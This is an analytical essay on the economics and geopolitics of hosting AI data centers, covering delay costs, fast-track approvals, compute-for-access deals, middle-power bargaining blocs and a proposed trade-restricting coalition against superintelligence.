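Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and trust the trends more than any single number. Companies keep much of the relevant data private. The researchers have moderate-to-high confidence in the American construction times but only moderate-to-low confidence in the others. Their estimate for an Indian site on the grid, for example, relies mostly on two projects by one operator. They also assume that a data center earns the same revenue everywhere, although cloud prices in South Korea were 23 percent higher in January 2026.

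A 100-megawatt site is also small by current standards. The largest cluster that Epoch AI tracked in March 2026 had about ten times that capacity. Most costs grow in proportion to size, so multiplying the results by ten gives a rough estimate for a frontier site.

### What a delay costs

| Change at the American site | Lost value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
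| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

The moderate tariff is 20 percent on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it.

A new site at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month, yet a three-month delay costs only $178 million because the company still receives the income later and also pays for its chips later. As a simple check, delaying $10 billion by a year at a 6 percent discount rate reduces its present value by $566 million, close to the model's $543 million. Delaying it by three months reduces its present value by $145 million, so the model's $178 million may be a little high.

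The model discounts by whole years, which makes its results uneven. A slightly longer delay can push a large chip purchase into the next year and appear to save money. This is why the first six months of delay seem to cost more than the next six.

Discounting probably misses part of the loss to a frontier developer. If the company's next model has to wait for the data center, a rival with a better model may attract customers and use that model to speed up its research. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think opening the largest sites months earlier is worth billions of dollars. Even without the effect of competition, a three-month delay at a site ten times the size would cost about $1.8 billion.

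### How delay changes the ranking

The UAE ranks first of the ten countries, followed by the United States, Finland, Canada and India. Germany ranks last. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

| Change in construction time | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| The United States builds nine months faster | It rises from second to first |
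| The United States takes a year longer | It falls from second to fifth |
| India builds a year faster | It rises from fifth to second |
| War delays the UAE by eighteen months | It falls from first to fourth |

A site in the UAE is worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States, or about $350 million. The UAE could therefore impose a condition that delayed a project by almost six months and still match an American site with no such condition. Germany already has the largest disadvantage in the group, and a rule that slowed its projects further would add to it.

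The UAE's lead excludes the effects of the war with Iran that began in February 2026. In a short-war scenario, a six-month delay and higher shipping and insurance costs leave the Emirati site 1.7 percent behind the American one. In a longer war it is 7.8 percent behind, and the UAE drops to sixth place. A member of a host club might therefore compete with outsiders whose appeal as hosts changes much faster than the club's rules.

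The American losses only approximate those other hosts would face. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the results are similar elsewhere but vary with starting costs. British industry pays about three times as much for electricity as American industry, so doubling the price would do more damage in Britain. The delay figures should apply more accurately to other hosts, because most of the money is spent on chips, which cost about the same everywhere.

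### A company's choice between two sites

Suppose a company can build in a member state or in an outside state, and the two sites are otherwise equal. It prefers the member's site if

d + k < s + x

Here d is the value lost through any delay the hosting condition causes, and k is the direct cost of complying with it. The company saves s through benefits available only in member states, and x is any extra charge it would face at the outside site. All four are present values over the life of the data center.

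If the condition adds three months and almost no other cost, d is $178 million. Members must save the company that much in some other way, or the outside site must carry an equal charge. A combination of the two also works, such as a $100 million saving and a $78 million charge.

| Condition and benefit in the member state | Charge on the outside site that would make the two equal |
|---|---|
| Inspection adds three months | $178 million |
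| Inspection adds six months | $353 million |
| Inspection adds three months, and fast-track approval saves three | None |
| Inspection adds six months, and fast-track approval saves three | $178 million |
| Inspection causes no delay but costs $2 million a year | About $17 million |

The last row gives the present value of 12 yearly payments, discounted at 6 percent. It is less than 0.2 percent of the site's value, and a cost that small would rarely decide where a company builds.

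The moderate server tariff costs a site almost exactly as much as a three-month delay. An outside host would be unlikely to tax its own data centers, so a country that exports servers or a market that buys AI services would have to impose the charge. Members could instead cut the company's electricity bill by about 40 percent, but that would take public money, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to subsidize such a profitable industry.

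Extra customers would be a cheaper reward. In the model, a 5 percent rise in revenue increases the site's value by about 8.5 percent. At that rate, a 1 percent rise in revenue would add about $170 million, nearly enough to offset three months of delay. Member governments might bring in that revenue by buying AI services only from inspected data centers, if the purchases were new business for the site.

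### When an inspection causes delay

The cost of an inspection depends largely on when it takes place. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so an inspection that stops the project early ties up relatively little of the company's money. If inspectors delay the opening of a finished building, expensive chips sit idle and lose value as newer ones come out.

*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Feldman 2026) discusses security measures that would fall at different points in this schedule. A host could approve building-access rules and screen staff during construction. Vetting the hardware is harder to fit in because the chips arrive last. Inspectors could check them at the factory, or in batches as they arrive, because a site in the model takes a year to grow from first operation to full capacity.

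Reports on training runs can wait until the data center opens, and inspectors can return while it operates. A club that wanted strict conditions at low cost would therefore schedule as many checks as possible after opening and give inspectors a firm deadline for any that must come before it. But a host would find it harder to refuse a site that is already earning money and serving customers.

### Fast-track approval as a member-only benefit

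If a hosting condition delays a data center by three months, a fast track that saves three months offsets the cost. A fast track also costs the government less than a tax break. India has announced a 20-year tax holiday for foreign data-center operators. It could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than $500 million, roughly the value of opening a year earlier, but the Indian treasury would lose the revenue.

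Several governments already offer faster treatment to selected projects. Britain hopes that its AI Growth Zones will shorten waits for a grid connection by up to five years. Australia promises regulatory priority to data centers that serve its national interests, for instance by paying for renewable energy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster treatment for projects that meet such criteria, and a host club could add its inspection standard to those criteria.

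Speeding up a project requires shortening the stage that holds it up. One operator told the researchers that companies usually seek permits for several sites at once and that getting electricity is a bigger obstacle. Faster planning approval would save no time if the finished building still had to wait for a grid connection. An earlier connection would save time, and so would a prompt permit for temporary generators. A Texas regulator took 11 days in January 2025 to approve the gas turbines for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene.

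Moving one project up the queue for power can push another back, but many requests are speculative. Industry insiders report that two-thirds of data centers' requests disappear when developers have to pay. A host could charge a fee to clear speculative requests from the queue. Giving inspected projects priority would then do less harm to everyone else.

A fast track is a weak reason to join a club, however, because any country can create one alone. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that the US Senate passed a bill in November to speed up reviews of power plants and transmission lines. An outside host that also saved three months would regain its original advantage. A member might also keep its fast track and drop the inspections, which would make its sites more attractive than before. The fast track can compensate a company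 for a safety rule, but it does not by itself give a government a reason to keep the rule.

Club members could agree to accept one another's inspections, a benefit no country can create alone. A company that had passed the security review in Finland would not have to repeat the common parts in Canada. This would save the most time for companies building in several member states. A country that left would keep its own planning office, but other members would no longer automatically accept its inspections.

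Members could also speed up their reviews of one another's investments. This benefit would be large in a group that included the United States, where most of the investing companies are based. In a club of smaller hosts, it would matter mainly for exceptions such as the UAE's MGX fund, which is backing a French data-center venture worth more than $30 billion.

Fast tracks would also help some members much more than others. Germany could cut three months from its 42 and still have room to cut more. The UAE already builds quickly, partly because its officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, so it would need another reason to join. If it stayed out, companies could build outside the club at what was already the most valuable site in the model.

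### A coalition without a penalty

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a democratic coalition that would combine several of these benefits. It would be a loose network led by the United States, with no formal organization and no requirement to agree on every part of AI policy. Its members could share fast tracks and reporting standards and recognize one another's safety tests. Different groups could work on different problems.

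Such a network could probably sustain light conditions. A common reporting standard might even save companies money by replacing several national ones, in which case no government would need a reward for keeping it. Nordhaus's model likewise gives reason to expect members to keep an inexpensive commitment but not a costly one. If a condition added six months to every project, a member could attract investment by abandoning it, and the others would have no penalty to impose.

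The paper does mention a stronger option, giving members preferential access to exported chips. That would make the network more like a supplier club, with members dependent on Washington for the reward. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) also favors American partnerships with Gulf hosts, but with safeguards to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in AI compute. A host that expected such a limit on its compute would value membership less.

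A network led by Washington also needs American companies to be free to build abroad. On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened them with "a tremendous tax" if they did. He said his administration would not let a proposed data center in Finland go ahead (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Trump gave no details and had not yet told his own officials, so he may not carry out the threat. But Finland is near the top of the Carnegie ranking and the kind of ally the coalition would rely on.

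If the tax applied equally to every foreign site, it would make members and outsiders less attractive compared with the United States but would not change a company's choice between them. Domestic opposition to data centers makes foreign sites more attractive. ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) describes communities that block municipal permits as a bottleneck. If opposition delayed an American project by a year, the tax would have to exceed about $543 million to keep a company from moving to a foreign site that had been equally good before the delay.

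### Could hosts use compute as OPEC uses oil?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also compare a bloc of AI hosts with OPEC, the group of oil exporters that coordinates its members' production. They argue that even a single-digit share of the world's compute "would likely be enough to inflict real costs" if the bloc could credibly take it offline. The European Union, with less than 5 percent, would fall in that range.

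The comparison has some force because countries can store oil for an emergency but cannot stockpile the work of a data center. The immediate losses would also be very unequal. Under the model's assumptions for the United States, a new 100-megawatt site that earned nearly $200 million a month would spend less than 5 percent of that on electricity, so closing it for a month would cost the local power company less than $10 million. The host would also lose some tax revenue.

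The effect on the rest of the world could be modest. Suppose all data centers were busy 70 percent of the time, as in the model, and a bloc switched off 5 percent of the world's compute. Data centers elsewhere could take over the work by raising their use to about 74 percent. In practice the work would not move so smoothly, since some data centers are already full and a large training run needs many chips in one place. The damage would fall mainly on companies with important work inside the bloc, so the hosts would have more leverage over particular developers than over the world as a whole.

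Oil exporters also gain something when they cut production, because the oil they still sell brings a higher price. If hosts shut down data centers and compute became more expensive, the extra income would go to the owners of those still running. Oil left in the ground can be sold later, but a chip that sits idle for a year is a year closer to replacement. A host that carried out the threat would hurt itself, and Nordhaus doubts that governments would do this to enforce a climate agreement.

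Foreign ownership limits the threat further. A government can cut the power to a data center that Microsoft owns, but that doesn't give it control of the models inside. Some governments also can't act quickly. The UAE could order a state-owned utility to cut the power, whereas a European government might first have to satisfy regulators and courts.

The company could respond by withholding updates, without which a model running in a local data center soon falls behind. The host would also need new chips every few years. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes research at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory that compares AI with combat aircraft. A country that buys aircraft it cannot build still depends on a supplier that can cut off access. Switching off compute might therefore win the host one concession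 while its chips were new, but weaken its position when it needed replacements.

Future investors would also take the threat into account. In the Carnegie paper's short-war scenario, insurance costs the company 0.5 percent of its capital spending each year. If fear of a political shutdown added the same premium to a $4 billion site, the company would pay $20 million a year, with a present value of about $168 million over 12 years. The threat alone would cost a future project almost as much as a three-month delay. If one member state used the threat, investors might demand the premium in every member state, which would give the others a reason to leave the club.

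A club could reduce that fear by closing data centers only as the last step in enforcing its safety rules. An inspector who found stolen model weights or an undeclared training run could order one data center to stop, on published grounds and with a right of appeal. Companies that followed the rules would have little reason to demand a higher return, and the members would not need a large share of the world's compute to make the order effective.

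## Guaranteed access to frontier models in return for hosting

Hosting a data center full of American chips doesn't entitle a country to use the models that run there. When the United States withdrew two Anthropic models from foreigners in June 2026, host states lost access too. Governments now want a promise that the best models will stay available, and some analysts think they could get one by offering developers a place to build quickly. If a club could secure that promise only for its members, states would have a strong reason to join.

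### What each side gives

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this trade compute-for-access and explained it in a July 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The host helps a developer open a data center quickly, which relieves the developer's shortage of computing power for inference. In return, the developer promises to sell in the host country any model it sells on the open market in the United States. Leicht calls this access parity. This demand is fairly modest, because the host's companies would still pay for the model and the host would have no claim on models that the developer reserves for governments or selected partners.

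Developers also have reason to build abroad because keeping all their data centers in one country exposes them to its politics, including local opposition to new sites. But spreading out is only practical if the foreign site opens on time. Leicht thinks a country that could deliver a gigawatt within one to two years would have a strong offer. Few hosts could do this. In the Carnegie model, even a site a tenth of that size takes nearly three years in Britain and longer in Germany. The slower hosts would need fast-track approval before they had much to trade.

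The offer may also lose value with time. In an earlier essay, Leicht advised middle powers (most advanced economies other than the United States and China) to negotiate as soon as they can, arguing that the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important.

### Making the promise binding

Most foreign customers use a model through a subscription or a connection to the developer's servers, and the developer can change the terms. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes that governments instead back long-term framework agreements with developers. Each agreement would cover the government's own use and set minimum terms for private customers. He describes three dangers and a different protection against each.

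| What could go wrong | Protection | What the host still risks |
|---|---|---|
| The developer raises prices or offers a weaker version | The right to switch to other developers' models, including in the same data center | Switching takes time and money |
| The developer rations access when computing power is short | Suppliers in several countries, and enough computing power at home | A supplier can exaggerate a shortage to escape its contract |
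| The developer or its government cuts off access | Secure local data centers for vital uses, and a fallback model from an ally, such as one by the French company Mistral | The fallback is weaker than the best American models |

A parity clause would need to specify the version of the model, the release date, the price and the limits on use. Otherwise a developer could comply with it and still release the model in the host country six months late. The host would also need a remedy if the developer broke the clause. It could refuse permits for the developer's next expansion or give its reserved electricity to a rival, which would probably worry the developer more than a fine.

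No contract with a company can overrule an American export order. Leicht argues that a developer with large investments abroad would lobby Washington for an exemption. He expects this to work when a restriction is mainly commercial, since it is hard to argue that a model safe enough to sell to every American business is too dangerous for allies. But a developer can't do much more than lobby. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* argues that Anthropic would not leave the country to escape the government's control, because it depends on American investors and on the computing power it has already arranged.

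A promise from the US government would deal with export orders directly. In a February 2026 paper, the London research institute Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to put access guarantees, and the conditions for suspending them, into a bilateral agreement. Leicht prefers contracts with developers, because Washington can reopen its agreements over an unrelated dispute. A host would be safest with both, since the promise to supply the model has to come from the developer, who can't rule out an export order by the government.

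Leicht pointed out that access parity with Americans would not have helped in June, because Americans had lost Fable 5 too. An ordinary parity clause also would not have covered the more restricted Mythos 5, which was never on open sale. For such models, Leicht expects that foreign users will have to meet shared security standards, probably set by Washington, that also limit their ties to China.

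### What hosts have obtained so far

Leicht knew of no hosting deal that guaranteed access to frontier models. The UAE's deal came closest. Chatham House counts access to advanced models among the concessions the UAE won as the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program. Leicht thinks the UAE could not ask for much, because persuading Washington to export the chips was already difficult. Both may be right, since a favored customer can get models early without any right to keep them.

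When OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025, it promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority use of the site's computing power. OpenAI has since partly withdrawn, and Leicht describes the project as now more of a Microsoft one. A host that wants such a promise to outlast a change of tenant should write it into the site's permit.

The Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States mentions AI models but does not guarantee Britain access to them. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the deal rests on an informal memorandum covering joint research, common standards and the promotion of data center and AI model exports. Technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal. In December 2025, Leicht says, the United States brought food safety standards into the negotiations. OpenAI later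 backed away from its British data center, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Talks restarted in February 2026, but Kirkwood reports that the two governments remain stuck on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

### Can a club keep access for its members?

Under Leicht's trade, a country gets access to frontier models by hosting a data center, whether or not the country inspects it. A country outside the club with no safety rules could make the same deal with the same developer. To reserve access for club members, developers would have to turn down hosts without inspections and lose their business.

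The US government could make AI developers refuse customers in countries outside a host club, but it has its own aims. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes a system in which the US government decides who receives advanced models, on what terms and for which uses. At the G7 summit in June, officials discussed wider access for "trusted partners," which could be countries or companies, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. If companies can qualify individually, a British bank could get a restricted model whether or not Britain joined the club.

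While a model is openly sold, a guarantee of access is only insurance against losing it. Suppose a country's use of the best model is worth $4 billion a year. Losing access for 19 days, as users of Fable 5 did in June, would cost the country about $210 million at most, and less if its users could switch to an older model. The guarantee would be worth far more if the United States began to ration models for months at a time.

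A club has a better chance of giving its members exclusive access to models that are not on open sale. The security standards that Leicht expects Washington to demand overlap with the hosting conditions a club might set, such as staff screening and protection against theft. If Washington accepted the club's inspections as evidence that a country was secure, members would get access that outsiders lacked, and the US government would have its own reason to keep uninspected countries out. But the club would then have to follow Washington's priorities. For example, a standard written to stop China from stealing a model might not require anyone to report a dangerous training run.

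Reserved compute depends less on the US government. A host can require a developer to set aside part of a new data center for local users, and club members could promise one another a share during a shortage. Giving away a twentieth of a $10 billion site's capacity would cost its owner roughly $850 million by the Carnegie model's estimates, more than a one-year delay would. Members could instead pay the market price and still get priority. If a developer cut off access to its models, members could run a freely downloadable one on the reserved chips.

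### Bargaining together

After the June shutdown, the investor Judith Dada proposed in The Economist that middle powers combine their strengths to bargain for access. According to the blogger guywj's summary in *The Future's Not Set*, the Netherlands would contribute ASML's lithography machines, South Korea its memory chips and Japan its chipmaking equipment. Canada and Norway have energy, Germany has industrial data, and Britain has talent and security expertise.

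The plan is a response to the fact that these assets have given individual countries little leverage. According to guywj, ASML has mainly brought the Netherlands more American pressure, because Washington can retaliate over security, finance or trade. A group would be harder to intimidate. Bargaining together would also be much cheaper than building a rival model, which Leicht estimates would cost allied governments $500 billion over four years. If the bargaining failed, the same alliance could still try to build the model.

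However, the members would not contribute equally to the threat. South Korea could disrupt chip production by withholding memory, but if Canada refused to host a data center, the developer could build it elsewhere. South Korea would therefore take most of the risk of retaliation, while Canada would share the benefit. Chip suppliers would probably want something extra from the hosts, perhaps first claim on their reserved compute.

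The suppliers also have to trust one another. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) notes that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers. The United States could likewise respond to a threat from the bloc by funding substitutes, although nobody could replace ASML's machines quickly.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

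No bloc of the kind Dada proposed had formed by December 2026, but several of the countries in her plan had moved toward closer cooperation. Canada was the most active. In February it signed an AI declaration with Germany, and the two countries launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance for trusted partners (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Days later, Canada's AI minister met Norway's digital minister to discuss similar cooperation.

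Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney visited Europe in September, a trip that *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026) connected with the search for a way around American control of AI. During the visit, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen suggested making Canada an associate member of the EU (AFP, *EU chief pitches 'associate member' status for Canada*, 2026). Carney welcomed an alliance but set limits on membership. On October 30 the two sides launched the Canada-EU Alliance for the Future, promising to address shared economic security concerns and connect their supply chains more closely, on the principle of reciprocity (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada and the European Union building together an Alliance for the future*, 2026). That could become a basis for joint bargaining, though a shared threat to withhold supplies would require much more than closer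 supply chains.

Other agreements concern safety more than access. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which Canada also published, followed in November and describes safe AI that is "widely available to all" as a shared interest. These statements suggest that many governments would support common hosting conditions, but neither obliges a developer to supply a model.

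In April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would cooperate with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, and that this should not weaken its ties with the United States (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so.

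### How a separate offer splits a bloc

Britain might hesitate because its own access to frontier models is not guaranteed. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the country's AI Security Institute tests many frontier models before their release, but has no legal power to demand them and relies on developers' goodwill. In September the institute was not offered Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 to test. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) reports that officials suspected that the US government had a say in such decisions. By October 11 the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Britain therefore had good reason to protect its relationship with Washington, whatever it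 thought of a bloc.

Offers to individual countries can break up a bloc whose members would do better together. Suppose the United States starts rationing frontier models, and access is worth $4 billion a year to each host. The bloc's hosting condition costs each member $1 billion a year more than its own share of the safety gain. If the bloc stays united, each member has an 80 percent chance of access. To split the bloc, the United States offers one member a separate deal with no hosting condition and a 70 percent chance of access.

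If most of the others leave, a host that stays has only a 50 percent chance. The reliability of separate deals also falls to 40 percent, because Washington no longer needs to outbid anyone. The table shows one host's yearly gain.

| | The others stay | The others leave |
|---|---|---|
| This host stays | $2.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
| This host takes a separate deal | $2.8 billion | $1.6 billion |

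Each host gains $600 million by taking the separate deal, whatever the others do. But if they all take it, each ends up with $1.6 billion instead of $2.2 billion. Better access terms alone would hardly solve this, because even if the united bloc could raise its members' chance of access to 95 percent, staying would only match the separate deal.

Members would stay if leaving meant losing more than $600 million a year in benefits that the rest of the bloc controlled. Those benefits could include priority use of one another's reserved compute. Brookings suggests that governments make binding commitments to buy from one another, concentrating on industrial AI in regulated areas such as health care and transport, where American platforms are less entrenched. Members could also insist that every developer's contract include a clause extending any better terms for one member to all of them. This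 would make splitting the bloc more expensive, although the clause would not bind the US government.

The United States already has ties to some of the countries Dada's plan needs most. Britain, Japan and South Korea, three of the seven, signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, even Carney reportedly agreed at the June summit that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

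### Integration with the United States, or a bloc

Leicht would rather strengthen ties with the United States, which would build the models while its allies supplied data centers, chipmaking machines and the factories that turn discoveries made with AI into products. Each side would then need the other, and neither would pay to duplicate the other's work. He thinks a rival model is affordable in theory but politically unlikely. Building one would take about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips as well as American coding tools, and the United States could block exports of the chips and withhold the tools. Six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost.

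Most of these objections apply to building a model, and Leicht himself recommends that middle powers negotiate jointly for access. The main disagreement is over how far they should risk their ties with the United States to do so. Supporters of a bloc worry that integration leaves Washington free to decide later how much its allies' contributions are worth. Chatham House warns that a junior partner may have to adopt the superpower's rules even when they conflict with its own preferences. A host that wanted to inspect training runs could lose that right in exchange for access. Chatham House also argues that collective bargaining works best among countries that face a common threat, trust one another and can enforce discipline. A small group, such as the Nordic countries, might manage this more easily than the whole EU.

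Leicht would change his mind if Washington blocked hosting deals or restricted chips even for allied data centers. President Trump's threat in November to stop a project in Finland would meet that condition if he carried it out. Leicht would start a joint model project with Canada, as much of Europe as possible, Australia and New Zealand. He would not start with Britain, Japan and South Korea because they still expect more from their separate ties with the United States. A bargaining bloc with the same members would have ASML's machines and plenty of energy as leverage, but not Korean memory or Japanese chipmaking equipment.

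## A proposed middle-power agreement that penalizes outsiders

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a bloc that would restrict trade with countries that refused to join, whereas Judith Dada's proposed bloc would bargain with the United States for access to American models. Of all the AI proposals, the trade-restricting bloc comes closest to Nordhaus's climate club, because its penalty would work through trade and grow as more countries joined. But its aim goes far beyond conditions on data centers, since it is meant to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence.

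Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* attributes the paper to two AI safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI. One author, writing online as eva b, explains that middle powers can neither compete in a race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. They may fall back on a "Vassal's Wager", siding with a superpower and hoping it respects their sovereignty after it wins. A companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. On that view, middle powers have to act while they still have something to withhold.

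The agreement relies on a separate set of inspection rules, such as those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The middle-power paper discusses how a coalition could push other countries to accept such rules when neither superpower has agreed to them.

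### Export controls

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members. The harm to outsiders would depend on which states had joined. The authors name Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as countries that could delay a superpower's AI program by withholding supplies, but they expect the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. Withholding software would have less effect. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable AI models, China 15 and Europe three, according to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*.

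The cost of an export ban falls on the few members that have something to sell. The Netherlands would lose sales of ASML's machines, while Canada would lose almost nothing. The other members would therefore probably have to compensate the suppliers. Leicht calls using chip leverage "economically suicidal", though he thinks governments might try it if they became desperate enough.

Most host states buy their chips abroad, so they could not use this measure unless a supplier joined them. The supplier could then approve sales to inspected data centers automatically and review all others case by case, and it would lose far fewer sales than under a ban. Hosts do control what leaves their territory. If companies replace their chips every four years, as assumed in the Carnegie model, a host could stop them from sending the old ones to uninspected sites. This would be cheap to enforce but would cover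 only aging hardware.

### Do the precedents fit?

The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for its trade restrictions. The nuclear treaty lets members supply nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to countries without nuclear weapons only if inspectors can monitor the material. A host club could copy this rule closely, since it makes the sale depend on inspection.

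The nuclear treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues report that it generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined, withdrew and built them. The treaty also had the support of the strongest countries, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions when North Korea tested a weapon in 2006. The United States and China can each veto such a decision, so middle powers could not use the Council against either of them. Their agreement would instead require weaker states to restrain stronger ones.

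The ban on AI services from outsiders has an equivalent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have been barred since 2000 from buying certain chemicals from non-members. The nuclear treaty has no such ban. Members of the chemical convention could still buy those chemicals from one another, but middle powers that stopped buying American and Chinese AI would cut themselves off from the leading producers.

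### Why an import ban costs more than a small tariff

If members restricted AI services from outsiders, American developers would lose customers, but the members' own companies and hospitals would lose access to the best models. A strict ban would cut them off, as Washington cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in June, with no date for restoring access.

Nordhaus's tariff harms the country that imposes it much less than a ban would, and can even leave that country better off. Suppose people in a member state spend $10 billion a year on American AI services worth $16 billion to them, a net benefit of $6 billion. If the state imposes a 4 percent tariff, the sellers absorb half of it and purchases fall by 2 percent. If the state bans the services instead, users switch to other models and their net benefit falls to $2 billion.

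| Yearly effect on the member state | 4% tariff | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Users | −$190 million | −$4 billion |
| Government revenue | +$380 million | 0 |
| Total | +$190 million | −$4 billion |

The tariff column may be too favorable. While computing power is scarce, developers can easily sell to someone else and have little reason to lower their prices for a small country. Its users would then pay the whole tariff and the country would roughly break even, which is still far better than losing $4 billion. Scarcity would also make the ban hurt the developer less, because it could sell the freed capacity elsewhere.

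The damage from a ban would also spread beyond the people who use AI directly. A company that relied on a banned model to write software or design drugs would fall behind its foreign competitors. The loss would grow each year if the banned models improved faster than the substitutes.

Members could not quickly build equally good models. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can come close to that spending. Even Leicht's estimate for a rival allied model is much smaller.

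MIRI also proposes import bans, mainly to keep developers outside its agreement from undercutting companies that pay for safety and monitoring. Members would lose far less from a ban under that plan, because the United States and China would belong to the agreement and users could keep using the existing leading models.

A host club could limit the harm by applying its restriction to the data center, regardless of the developer's nationality. An American company could keep selling the same model in Finland if it ran the model at an inspected site. Finnish users would then lose little, and the company would pay to move the work. However, this rule would give the company no reason to accept inspection of the sites where it trains its models.

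### From sanctions to self-defense

The agreement would define a series of red lines for dangerous AI research and attach a penalty to each. Members would begin with tighter export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would all act at once, so that outsiders could predict the response and no member would face retaliation alone. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. The proposal's justification is that nuclear powers can deter one another indefinitely, whereas the winner of an AI race might gain permanent dominance.

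Targeted sanctions, such as freezing a laboratory's assets, would cost the members little, but an embargo on the United States would be ruinous for a country like Canada, which sends most of its exports there. Even if the members acted together, the United States could choose which one to punish, so they would need a common fund or a promise to buy the targeted member's goods to spread the losses evenly.

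Fixed penalties announced in advance could still help a host club. If a company refused an inspection, every member could suspend fast-track approvals for that company until it let inspectors in. A minister under pressure from the company could answer that the agreement required the suspension. The higher steps, such as an embargo or a military attack, would be out of proportion to a missing inspection certificate.

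### How the pressure would grow

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. This threshold would let governments sign early without immediately provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to work. Barrett suggests a similar delay for climate tariffs.

The population requirement would be harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce well over a fifth of the world's output but have less than a tenth of its people. They would need India or several other populous countries, and India has already joined two American-led groups, Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration. A host club would do better to base its threshold on chip supplies or spending on AI services, because having 20 percent of the world's population gives a club little leverage over a developer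 if few of those people buy the developer's products.

After that, the paper predicts that each new member will make joining more attractive to the rest, as happened under the Montreal Protocol. Eventually one superpower might see that it could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last holdout would face isolation.

At the starting threshold, though, countries with up to 80 percent of world output would still trade freely with outsiders. The United States and China together produce a little over 40 percent, so even if every other country joined, each would still have its own market and the other's. A superpower would also have to give up superintelligence to join, which it might not do just to hurt its rival.

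The paper acknowledges that the agreement would become harder to enforce over time. Diplomacy and trade penalties might be enough early on, but a government that believed superintelligence was close might accept enormous temporary losses to get there first. A host club should find it easier to secure compliance, because it would ask a developer only to admit inspectors, not to abandon its main goal.

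### Pressing members one at a time

The United States could weaken the coalition by targeting members individually, threatening one with tariffs and offering another more chips or better access to models. Chatham House describes the alternative open to each member as committing fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. Leicht sees "great rewards for defection" in the middle-power plan and no way for a government to back out gradually.

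Washington has already discouraged much looser cooperation. In July 2026 Elbridge Colby, the US Under Secretary of War, wrote that middle powers lacked a coherent basis for alignment and that a few allies might waste money and political capital on the idea. Hioe (2026) takes the length of Colby's argument as a sign that the idea bothers him. Lowy Institute's *Washington misreads middle power cooperation* replies that these countries were never trying to replace the United States and still want American engagement as they work more closely together. That may be true of supply-chain agreements and safety talks, but it would be hard for a coalition that threatened the United States with an embargo to make the same defense.

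When a reader raised the danger of the United States pressuring individual members, a co-author conceded that the first version of the plan did not address it and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. These penalties could help, but they could also fail.

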